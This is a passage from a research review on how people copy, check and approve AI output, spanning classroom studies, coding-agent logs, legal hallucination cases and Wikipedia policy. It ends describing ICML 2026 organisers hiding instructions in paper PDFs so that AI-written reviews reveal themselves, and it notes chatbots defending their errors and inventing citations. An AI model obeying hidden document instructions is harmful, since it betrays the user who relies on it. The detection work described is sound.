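Copying is only one way to avoid the work that an exam will test. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, 2026) studied 68 undergraduates who were learning to read and criticise research papers. Each week, the students read a paper and wrote discussion points, and most weeks they also wrote a critical summary. They could use AI if they reported the model, their prompts and its output. Staff gave credit for completing the assignments, regardless of quality. In three midterm exams, the students did the same kind of task without AI.

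Only 23 of the 68 reported using AI at all. The researchers sorted their requests into seven types, in three groups:

- **Student-driven:** improving the language of the student's own draft, and confirming the student's ideas
- **AI-driven:** suggesting ideas, summarising the paper, and writing the answer
- **Comprehension:** finding information in the paper, and explaining concepts

The table compares average exam marks, in percent. The first row covers students who had not used AI for any assignment before that exam.

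| | First midterm | Second midterm | Third midterm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use so far | 79.6 | 74.7 | 82.2 |
| Some AI use | 71.2 | 70.6 | 80.5 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that students noticed how using AI affected their marks and learned to use it in ways that helped them. That explanation fits the AI users' gain of about nine points between the first and third midterms, but not the second midterm, when the gap halved only because the other students' marks fell. Students who started out weaker may also have caught up through ordinary practice.

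The amount of AI use seemed to matter more consistently than the type. The seven students who used AI in at least half of the work they submitted scored seven or eight points lower on every exam than the 16 who used it less. Those lighter users scored within about three points of students who used none. Students who mostly made AI-driven requests scored about ten points lower on the first midterm than those who mostly started from their own text, but the two groups had similar marks after that. The groups were small, and the researchers ran no significance tests on these comparisons.

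Individual students show how much a total can hide:

- One heavy user asked only for summaries of the papers. This student's marks fell from 65% to 48% and then 38%.
- Another used AI for almost every assignment and in almost every way, but never to write a whole answer. This student's marks rose from 69% to 72% and then 79%.
- Two lighter users often had AI write whole answers, mostly late in the term. Their marks rose from 54% to 82% and from 65% to 84%, then slipped to 78% and 76%.

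The student with the steepest decline may not have copied any AI text. A paste log would not show that someone read an AI summary instead of a paper, even though they skipped the reading needed for the exam. The two students who had AI write their answers are more likely to have copied, yet they did better.

Park and colleagues classified what students requested but did not measure how much of the output ended up in their assignments. The reports included the output, so comparing its wording with that of the assignments could provide an estimate. Nobody scored the assignments for accuracy, so a student could have received full credit for a summary that misstated the paper's findings.

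### A course that made students explain their code

How carefully students treat copied work depends partly on whether they will need the material later. Four computer science students interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) admitted that, close to a deadline, they had copied quiz answers from AI and never looked at them again. One studied the material if an exam would cover it, but said "otherwise, I just copy the answer". When they had enough time, the same students preferred to understand how the AI had solved the problem.

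Fowles and colleagues studied an introductory programming course at Utah State that gave its 96 students a reason to review their code. When the course began to allow AI in autumn 2025, it also required each student to attend a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant or the instructor within 48 hours of every weekly deadline. Students described their solution in plain English and explained their code, and the interviewer ran the program on set inputs. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's grade, and a student who missed it got zero.

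The requirement resembles Sankaranarayanan's explanation gate, but students explained the code to a person after finishing the work. They could paste code without reading it, as long as they read it before the interview.

The pasted share of students' code rose from 61.0% to 68.1% once the course allowed AI. Effort did not measurably fall, though the researchers had expected it to. Students spent about as much time on their assignments and pressed about as many keys as the previous year's class.

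Students took the same two supervised exams as the classes of 2023 and 2024. The table shows how the 2025 averages compare.

| | Change from 2023 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First exam | +2.08% | +2.38% |
| Second exam | −0.15% | +1.76% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. A class can therefore paste more without doing noticeably worse in its exams, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pasting alone prevents learning.

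The interviews may explain the higher scores, but to make room for them the instructor also moved lectures to video and used class time for exercises, which alone could have raised scores. The exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, which might not detect a decline in a student's ability to write a program from scratch. Fowles and colleagues also compared whole classes, so we cannot tell from their results whether the students who pasted most had the lowest marks.

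In a survey at the end of the course, 90% of students said the interviews had motivated them to understand their code better. 65% thought the interviews had helped them avoid relying on AI too much, and 18% disagreed. Most spent less than 15 minutes preparing, usually by rereading their code. About a third of those who commented on what they disliked said that some interviewers were harsher or asked harder questions than others.

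Only 27 of the 92 students surveyed said that AI had written code for them, although the class pasted more than two thirds of the characters in its assignments. Some students may have under-reported their AI use, but the course allowed it, so they had little reason to hide it. The gap is another reason not to treat the share of characters pasted as the share that AI wrote.

The interviews could also have revealed AI errors that students had accepted, since the interviewer tested each program. Interview marks would be a closer measure of this than exam marks, especially if researchers recorded which faults came from AI and which from the student. Fowles and colleagues used only the exams to measure performance.

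### How much AI text students chose to submit

Students in a writing course can manage without pasting AI text even when their teachers allow a lot of it. *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (2026) describes six introductory classes that Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues taught at Boston University, in which AI could write up to half of a major assignment. The teachers gave students ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, taught them about its weaknesses and asked them to put any text it wrote in blue.

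After the term, 50 of the 89 students let the researchers analyse a paper. AI-written text, marked in blue, made up 8.2% of the words they had submitted. About half of the papers contained none, and in the rest the share was 13.2%. Whole paragraphs accounted for only 6.8% of the blue words, so students usually mixed AI-written phrases and sentences with their own.

In this class, students writing in English as a foreign language used less AI text than the others (5.2% of their words compared with 9.8%), though only 13 of the 50 students were in this group.

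The 8.2% may be too low, because it depends on students' honesty, those who relied heavily on ChatGPT may have been less willing to share their papers, and students did not have to mark small changes that ChatGPT suggested to their own sentences. The students had also chosen classes that encouraged experiments with AI, and their instructors discussed drafts with them individually, so the figure could be very different in a course that bans or ignores AI.

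The researchers also analysed 290 prompts from students who shared their chats. Students asked ChatGPT to write new text in 18.6% of these prompts, less often than they asked it to revise text (24.5%) or explain something (23.8%). But the type of request does not show how a student used the reply. Madsen Hardy and colleagues point out that someone might ask for an explanation of an article and then paste that explanation into a paper as a summary.

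That possibility matters because 32.4% of the blue passages summarised a source. A student can judge an AI-written argument by thinking it through, but has to go back to the source to check a summary. The researchers recorded the purpose of each passage but did not assess the quality of the papers, so the number of false summaries is unknown.

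## Records and surveys of everyday use

Software companies hold records of the ways many thousands of people use AI for their own work, sometimes over several years. These records can show how often people copy, keep or dispute AI output. They seldom show whether people accept its mistakes, because nobody planted errors in the output and usually nobody assessed the results.

### Two years of editor logs

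*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used logs from JetBrains code editors to compare 400 developers who used the company's AI assistant with 400 who never did. The logs run from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, to October 2024. The AI users had all used the assistant every month from April 2024 onwards.

The logs record events such as keystrokes and pastes, but not the code itself. The researchers counted a paste as external if the developer had not copied anything inside the editor beforehand. This count does not separate AI output from other outside text. For each type of event, they estimated how much a developer's monthly count changed with each passing month.

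| Change in the monthly count, per month | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| External pastes | +1 | +0.4 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

By the end of the two years, AI users were pasting in outside text about 23 more times a month than at the start, and non-users about nine more times.

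The true difference in copying could be much larger. The count misses any code the assistant inserted directly into the editor, and some non-users may have been pasting from ChatGPT throughout, since they had avoided only JetBrains's own assistant.

The rise in deletions is weak evidence that AI users were throwing out bad suggestions, because they were also typing far more. Non-users added about ten deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed. At that rate, the AI users' extra typing would account for about 60 of their 102 extra deletions. The log also counts backspacing over a typo the same as removing a whole function.

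Debugging is just as ambiguous. Sergeyuk and colleagues treat it as a sign of trouble with the code, but developers also start a debugger to check code. AI users wrote more code without starting the debugger more often, so their code may have had fewer faults per line, or they may have looked for faults less. Developers who adopted the assistant may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused the changes.

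### Accepting a suggestion and keeping it

Companies that make coding assistants often report an *acceptance rate*, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers take. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% in JetBrains editors, close to the 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022. Survival depends on what programmers do with those suggestions afterwards. Many programmers in the Copilot experiment by Mozannar and colleagues accepted suggestions to examine them, which raises the acceptance rate and may then lower survival.

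In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to AI code suggestions after 1,141 developers accepted them. The developers used an extension for the editor VS Code that offered suggestions from 20 models, most released in 2024 or early 2025. The extension saved the file whenever a developer paused for a second. The researchers traced each suggestion through the later copies, which gave them 5,831 editing histories and about 53,600 pairs of versions to compare.

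Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. If the same share applied in JetBrains editors, the fate of 100 displayed suggestions would be roughly

100 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 21 still in use after 15 minutes

The programmer would have accepted about nine more and then dropped them. This is only an illustration, since the two rates come from different tools, but it shows how an acceptance count can include a lot of code that the programmer soon rejected.

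Other studies give different survival figures. JetBrains Research's *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers later deleted almost a fifth of the code they had accepted and heavily rewrote about 7%. Like the laboratory figures for prose and code, these rates are hard to interpret without knowing what period they cover and what unit they count.

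Liang and colleagues found that developers usually either kept a suggestion almost whole or deleted it. In 36% of cases, developers added less than 5% of the final code themselves. The researchers conclude that developers expect AI code to be usable almost immediately and make little effort to adapt it.

Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers cleaned the data. To avoid tracking the wrong lines, they discarded versions that no longer closely resembled the original suggestion, except when the suggestion had been completely removed. About a third of the extracted snippets failed the similarity test. Some were probably unrelated code, but a suggestion that a developer had thoroughly rewritten could fail too. The filter would then remove some of the cases between "kept" and "deleted".

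The remaining edits were often substantial. More than half of the saved versions (56%) changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, for instance by fixing a syntax error, and 10% adjusted details such as names and values. Developers who change what a function does have presumably read at least part of it. As in the laboratory, an untouched suggestion could have been accepted with or without review.

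### Support workers who followed suggestions closely

The best evidence that copying AI output closely can be a good way to use it comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Over several months, 1,636 of them gained access to an AI system that suggested replies during chats, which they could send, change or ignore.

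The system's maker calculated each worker's *adherence*, the share of suggestions that the worker adopted. A suggestion counted as adopted if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. This measure detects copying better than a paste count because it includes retyped text.

Access to the system raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by about 15% on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then divided the workers into five groups by how closely they followed its suggestions in the first month. Productivity rose by about 10% in the least adherent group and by close to 25% in the most adherent. Workers who adhered more also tended to do better on resolution rates and customer satisfaction, though those patterns were less regular.

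There are good reasons copying might have worked here. The developers had trained the system on the company's own conversations and given extra weight to those of its best workers. The system made no suggestion when it had too little relevant data. If a suggested fix failed, the customer would usually say so within minutes. Sending the suggestion was a sensible choice for a new employee who would otherwise have written a worse answer.

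Copying did not seem to stop these workers from learning either. When the AI system broke down, workers who had used it still performed better than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The Turkish students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost it, but the support workers were copying mostly good examples and could see how customers responded to each one.

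Workers chose how closely to follow the system, so adherence may not have caused the larger gains. People may have followed more suggestions because the suggestions suited their work better. No one counted the wrong suggestions or recorded who sent them, so a worker with high adherence could have been good at rejecting errors or sent most of them.

The average worker adopted 38% of the system's suggestions, and the third of workers with the highest initial adherence adopted just over half. The study therefore suggests that people copy often but still turn down many suggestions.

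The most skilled workers did not become faster, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the system may have distracted these workers, or that they may have accepted its suggestions because doing so was easier than writing a better reply. The same rate of copying can therefore help one worker and slightly harm another, depending on what each would have written alone.

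### What a chat log records

Unlike editor logs, chat logs can show whether users question an answer. For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), researchers used AI models to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. They looked for 11 behaviours that they consider signs of skilled use, such as checking a fact, pointing out missing context or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

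In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. People are most likely to take away and use this kind of output. The table shows how these conversations differed from the others, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
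| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

When people wanted a finished product, they gave more instructions but questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests they may have been less critical because the output looked finished. But they may also have had less need to question it, because a page layout contains fewer facts to check than a legal analysis, and a person can test an app by using it. The classification does not distinguish between these explanations.

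Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often and identified missing context four times as often when they built on its earlier answers instead of taking the first one and moving on. This does not necessarily mean that longer conversations make people more critical, because someone who is unhappy with an answer will both object to it and ask for another.

The sample also leaves out anyone who asked one question, copied the answer and left, because it includes only conversations with several exchanges. Single exchanges were common among the survey workers whom Sehgal and colleagues studied.

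The biggest limitation of chat logs is that they don't record what users do outside the chat window. A travel writer who pastes a false sentence about Venezuela and then corrects it leaves the same log as one who pastes it and publishes it uncorrected.

A chat log cannot show whether a person:

- pasted the answer anywhere, or only read it
- compared it with another source or with what they already knew
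- ran the code, or showed the draft to a colleague
- changed the text before using it, or threw it away

Anthropic acknowledges most of these gaps. Of the 24 behaviours in the framework it used, 13 happen outside the conversation. The number of users who check facts in the chat is therefore a minimum for the number who check at all, and the others did not necessarily copy without checking.

Asking the chatbot questions is also a weak way to check its output if it defends its errors, as the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' experiment did.

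### What people say about their checking

Surveys can cover steps that logs don't record, but people may not know or admit what they do. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and others (a different team from the one behind CoAuthor), people who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer websites. The survey doesn't show that confidence led to mistakes. If an AI system has been reliable on similar work, a person may be more confident in it and need to think less about its output.

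Akhoroz and Yildirim (2025) surveyed 143 students on a game development course for *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant*. They conclude that programmers do not passively accept AI answers, since students described rewording their questions, asking for explanations and comparing several outputs. But they asked students which strategies they used, which invites students to name some, and did not record how often students used them. Hak and colleagues' recordings of beginners showed that such accounts can also be unreliable.

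Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. All of them used *coding agents*, AI systems that can edit files and run commands as well as write code. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents produced. The developers checked it in several ways:

- 63% compared it with the requirements
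- 56% inspected *diffs*, which are line-by-line displays of what has changed
- 38% relied on automated tests
- 21% asked another developer to review it
- 12% used another AI tool

Half (51%) also found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' framework, the effort of checking has risen with the volume of output, so some developers may skip checks they still think are worthwhile in principle.

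Copying can also affect survey data. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. An answer in one excluded submission began "A strong survey response would be:", which the respondent had apparently pasted from a chatbot without rereading it.

#### Stated and logged behaviour

In the JetBrains study, Sergeyuk and colleagues analysed logs and surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI. Half said that AI had not changed how often they edited their code, and 43.5% said they now edited it more. In the logs, deletions rose by about 102 a month among AI users. For code from outside sources, 37.1% of those surveyed reported using more, 19.4% less and 43.5% the same. External pastes rose slightly in the logs.

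JetBrains Research concludes that developers are largely unaware of how their behaviour has changed. That may be true, but the survey and the logs covered different people, so the study cannot show that any individual misjudged their own habits. Asking "How often do you edit your code?" also measures something different from counting presses of the delete key. Someone who types and deletes twice as much as before could truthfully answer that nothing has changed.

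One developer told the interviewers about AI-written code, "I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy." The closest measure in the logs is the number of debugging sessions, which did not rise among AI users, but this count would not include rereading code. A proper comparison would require asking people about a particular piece of work and then examining the record of that work.

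### When an agent edits the files

A programmer who works with a coding agent may never paste anything, because the agent reads the project, changes several files and runs commands itself. This is still copying, but there is no paste to record, and the editor may not record an accepted suggestion either. Studies therefore have to use other events to measure copying.

| Event | What a log can record | What it leaves open |
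|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The request and the user's reply | Whether the user read the request |
| Opening a changed file | Which file, and for how long | Whether the user would have noticed a fault |
| Running tests | The result, and who started them | Whether the tests cover the fault |
| Interrupting or objecting | When it happened and what the user wrote | Which faults the user missed |
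| Committing the code | Which of the agent's lines remain | Whether anyone read them |

A *commit* saves a version of the code to the project's history. Committing pasted code is the closest programming equivalent to handing in an essay that still contains pasted text.

#### From the agent's output to the commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. The logging software linked each session to the resulting commits and marked every line as written by a person or an agent. This let the researchers trace the agents' output into the committed code, which they could not have done from chat logs alone.

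Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Developers chose to leave out about 30%, and the agents had overwritten most of the rest.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a style known as *vibe coding*. Developers in these sessions committed 65.0% of the agent's output, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote more of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the vibe coders may have committed more because the output was better or because they examined it less.

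An automatic scan for security flaws supports the second explanation. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both wrote code and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. This comparison is inconclusive because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of programs, and the scanner finds only the flaws it is designed to detect.

Users corrected the agent, rejected its output or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, and did so about equally often in all three kinds of session. Yet vibe coders' commits had more than three times as many flaws per line, so counting objections would not have identified the riskier code. Vibe coders may have objected mainly to problems they could see, such as a missing button or a program that crashed.

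A lack of human intervention is also hard to interpret. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 *pull requests* (proposals to add changes to a project) written by GitHub's Copilot agent. In 58% of them, no person intervened in the agent's work. When people did intervene, they usually did so briefly, with a median of two rounds, and often made small, specific requests. But a developer can read a proposal carefully and approve it without asking for changes, so the 58% does not measure how many proposals went unreviewed.

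#### Approving commands

An agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or opens a sensitive file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%. To find out whether people are reading the requests, researchers need to know which ones should have been refused.

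In a test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that testers paid less attention as the requests repeated.

The result is stronger evidence of unchecked approval than any of the approval rates. But the testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, where a mistake could have had consequences for them. Anthropic also published the experiment to support a product change, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

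In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action, such as connecting to the internet or running a destructive command, without close review. This was true of 61% of those who said they reviewed most or all of the code and 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful. Of these developers, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. People who use agents heavily may hear about more problems and face more requests for approval, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This may be because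 a diff gives them something specific to check, or because careful people choose to inspect diffs.

#### Automatic approval and interruptions

Users can also let the agent proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code gave full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

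Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one, so seldom needs to interrupt it, while an experienced user lets it run and steps in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, adds that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may just have taken time to change it.

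The rise in interruptions makes it harder to treat automatic approval as a sign of inattention, but it does not show that oversight improved. An agent that runs without pausing does more in each turn, so the user has more occasions to interrupt it. Users with hundreds of sessions also liked the product enough to stay. Finally, users can interrupt only for problems they notice while the agent is working.

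Skilled users also hand over more with each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice's. Sessions rated intermediate or higher for expertise ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

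Treating a large share of agent-written code as a warning sign would therefore flag many of the most capable users. However, the link between expertise and success is partly built into the ratings, because an AI model judged both from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. The researchers also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

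It is less clear whether people have a stable habit of letting agents work unsupervised. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Neither explained the remaining 70%. The variation between developers gives some support for a personal tendency, but it could also appear if some developers favoured high numbers on any rating scale.

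Starting on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. A classifier now decides on most actions that a user would once have approved, so records of these sessions contain fewer approval clicks. To tell whether a person examined an agent's work, researchers will have to rely more on which files the person opened, which tests they chose to run and what they changed before the commit.

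## Published documents that contain unread AI output

Readers can sometimes tell, without a log, that somebody pasted AI output into a finished document. In August 2025 a judge in New York found the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text" in a lawyer's brief. The line is a chatbot's remark to its user, and anyone who had read the page with moderate care would have deleted it.

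Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rulings in the case, reports that the lawyer had let other people use his login for the court's filing system, and that they had filed papers he did not write, review or authorise. The remark therefore proves that somebody pasted text without reading it, but not that the lawyer did, even though the brief carried his typed signature. The judge recommended penalties for other misconduct and treated the remark as evidence that the lawyer had stopped supervising what was filed in his name.

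### What each kind of trace shows

| Trace in the document | Did someone copy AI output? | Did someone fail to check? | Is the content wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's remark to its user | Almost certainly | Yes, at least the final version | Not necessarily |
| A leftover interface code | Almost certainly | Probably | Not necessarily |
| A citation to a work that does not exist | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

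A leftover chatbot remark shows only that nobody read the final version closely. A researcher might write a paper, check every figure, ask a chatbot to polish the English and paste the reply without reading it. The paper would then contain the remark even though its results were correct.

Interface codes are fragments that a chatbot's web page would normally hide or turn into a link. The Decoder's *Here’s how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* gives the example "turn0search0", which ChatGPT has been leaving in text since February 2025. An author wouldn't type this code by accident, but could read every sentence and take it for a formatting fault, so it is weaker evidence of unread copying than a whole sentence addressed to the user.

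An invented citation can reach a document by several routes. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an appeal, *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a lawyer cited two cases that do not exist and included a false quotation. The lawyer denied using AI at the hearing, then wrote to the court that the cases came from another brief, which nobody could locate. If that is true, an AI system probably invented the cases for someone else, and lawyers then copied them from one brief to another. Either way, the lawyer failed to check the citations, since a search of a legal database would have shown that the cases were missing. The court reprimanded the lawyer but went no further, partly because the invented cases supported a legal standard that neither side disputed.

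### Chatbot phrases in scholarly papers

Readers have found chatbot phrases in journals, conference proceedings and textbooks from highly respected publishers. Researchers analysed the first 768 suspected cases of undeclared AI use they had collected, mostly by looking for wording typical of chatbots. Publishers had corrected very few of them, and the corrections were often inadequate.

A stray AI phrase in a published paper is a more serious failure than one in a student's essay, because co-authors, reviewers and editors all had a chance to notice it. The examples also seemed to appear in journals with more citations and higher publication fees, where one would expect better editing. However, those journals probably have more readers, so someone is more likely to spot and report a stray phrase.

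The 768 examples are weak evidence of how many papers contain AI text. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) covers a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, about one in 40 of those the researchers suspected. That ratio implies roughly 3,000 suspected papers, or 4% of the sample. Many of their authors may have read and corrected the AI text line by line. Not disclosing AI use isn't evidence of carelessness, and the researchers think fear of stigma may explain it.

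Some conference organisers now penalise both undisclosed AI use and errors in AI output. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced that it would reject papers from its 2026 edition if their authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. It also holds authors responsible for whatever a model writes for them, including invented references.

### Invented cases in court

Courts have dealt with invented citations since at least 2023, when a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. He finds them through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according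 to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers court decisions about false material that AI produced. It leaves out what Charlotin calls the necessarily wider universe of fake citations and AI use in filings. An error appears in the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision.

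Lee (2026), a barrister, uses a looser standard than Charlotin in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. He includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and warns that an entry does not establish that anybody used AI. His 100 entries would therefore overstate the number of proven cases. Charlotin's narrower rule, however, may exclude real cases.

People without lawyers account for most of the cases in both collections. In Lee's, they make up 64% of entries and lawyers or their teams 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee points out that these shares do not show which group makes mistakes more often. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many documents each files and how many of those contain AI output.

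Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a seller of legal documents, analyzed 3,609 such errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A clerk can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real one to discover that it does not support the argument.

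#### Why a falling count does not show more checking

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and, as of late November, 117 in the fourth. The decline began from a high level, since the 574 US cases in the first half of 2026 already exceeded the 526 in all of 2025.

The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Rulings can also come many months after filings, so the count lags behind what lawyers are doing.

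Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before. If 1,000 people each paste a brief unread and the model invents a case in 10% of them, 100 briefs are faulty. A new model that halves that rate reduces the number to 50, though all 1,000 people still paste unread. The count of invented cases could fall while unchecked copying grew.

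### From a brief to a default judgment

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) traces an error from start to finish in *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in New York. The defendant's lawyer wanted the claim dismissed. By his own account, he searched the internet for supporting cases and then put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He never looked up the citations himself.

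A brief filed in June 2025 cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. It also attributed quotations to some of the other cases that those cases did not contain.

His account doesn't make clear whether the invented cases came from the search or were added during the three rounds of AI review. If they came from the search, the reviews failed to remove them. Either way, he asked AI to do the checking, as the BCG consultants and the programmers learning Trio often did.

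The court ordered him to explain himself. His reply, which also appeared to be AI-written, contained another false citation. Judge Failla warned him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. While the matter was still open, he submitted a further brief citing another nonexistent case.

At a hearing in August 2025 he admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem. The judge said she objected to his repeated refusal to verify what he filed, not to the use of AI in legal research and writing.

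The case is also a rare record of a person who made this mistake once and then accepted errors again in later work. It would be unwise to generalise from him, though, because judges write long opinions about lawyers who repeat the offence but have no reason to write again about those who start checking after the first embarrassment.

### Wikipedia's deletion rules

Wikipedia's volunteer editors face the same problem but have fewer ways to find out who did what. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed to let administrators delete some AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion, 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

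An article qualified for deletion under Wikipedia's rapid deletion policy if it contained a chatbot's remark to its user, such as "Here is your article about". According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the reasoning was that someone who leaves such a remark in place has not even proofread the text. Two other signs were problems with citations, such as references to works that do not exist.

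Editors later removed the reference to human review from the rule's name. In June 2026, Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing still listed the rule as "LLM-generated pages without human review" (LLM stands for large language model). By October the name was "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". The change is sensible, because an administrator can often establish that a chatbot wrote a page but can only infer that nobody reviewed it.

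In March 2026 English Wikipedia also banned the use of AI to write or rewrite articles, except for copy-editing one's own text and for translation. Reviewing the output no longer makes it acceptable. However, the policy cautions editors against accusing each other on the basis of style. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes its warning that "Some editors may have similar writing styles to LLMs" and notes that sanctions require more evidence than style.

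#### Treating past copying as a prediction

Wikipedia editors may presume that a user who has copied AI text before has done so again. Under Wikipedia's rules on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once editors determine that a user has a history of AI use, they may reverse a series of that user's edits without reviewing each one. They can also propose deleting pages that the user largely wrote alone.

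The procedure saves volunteers a great deal of work, since pasting an article takes seconds and comparing it with its sources may take hours. But it provides weak evidence, because unless someone reviews the removed edits, there is no way to know how many were false, and the assumption goes untested.

#### A warning at the moment of pasting

Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. Readers would never see this data in the published article, but the warning gives the person a chance to remove the text.

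Whether the warning appears depends on how people copy the text. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers and volunteers discuss the software, one tester saw it appear for several paragraphs copied by hand from Claude and for text copied from Gemini. Another found that pasting from the clipboard on a phone did not trigger it.

### Hidden instructions

An organiser can plant a trace in AI output, rather than wait for a chatbot to leave one, by hiding an instruction in a document in a form that a model will read but a person would not see. If a reader gives the document to a model and copies the reply, the copied text will contain something the organiser can search for.

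*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, tested their own peer reviewers. Some reviewers worked under a rule that allowed limited AI help, and others had agreed to use none. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper that directed AI models to include two particular phrases in their reviews.

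They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. That list yields about

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

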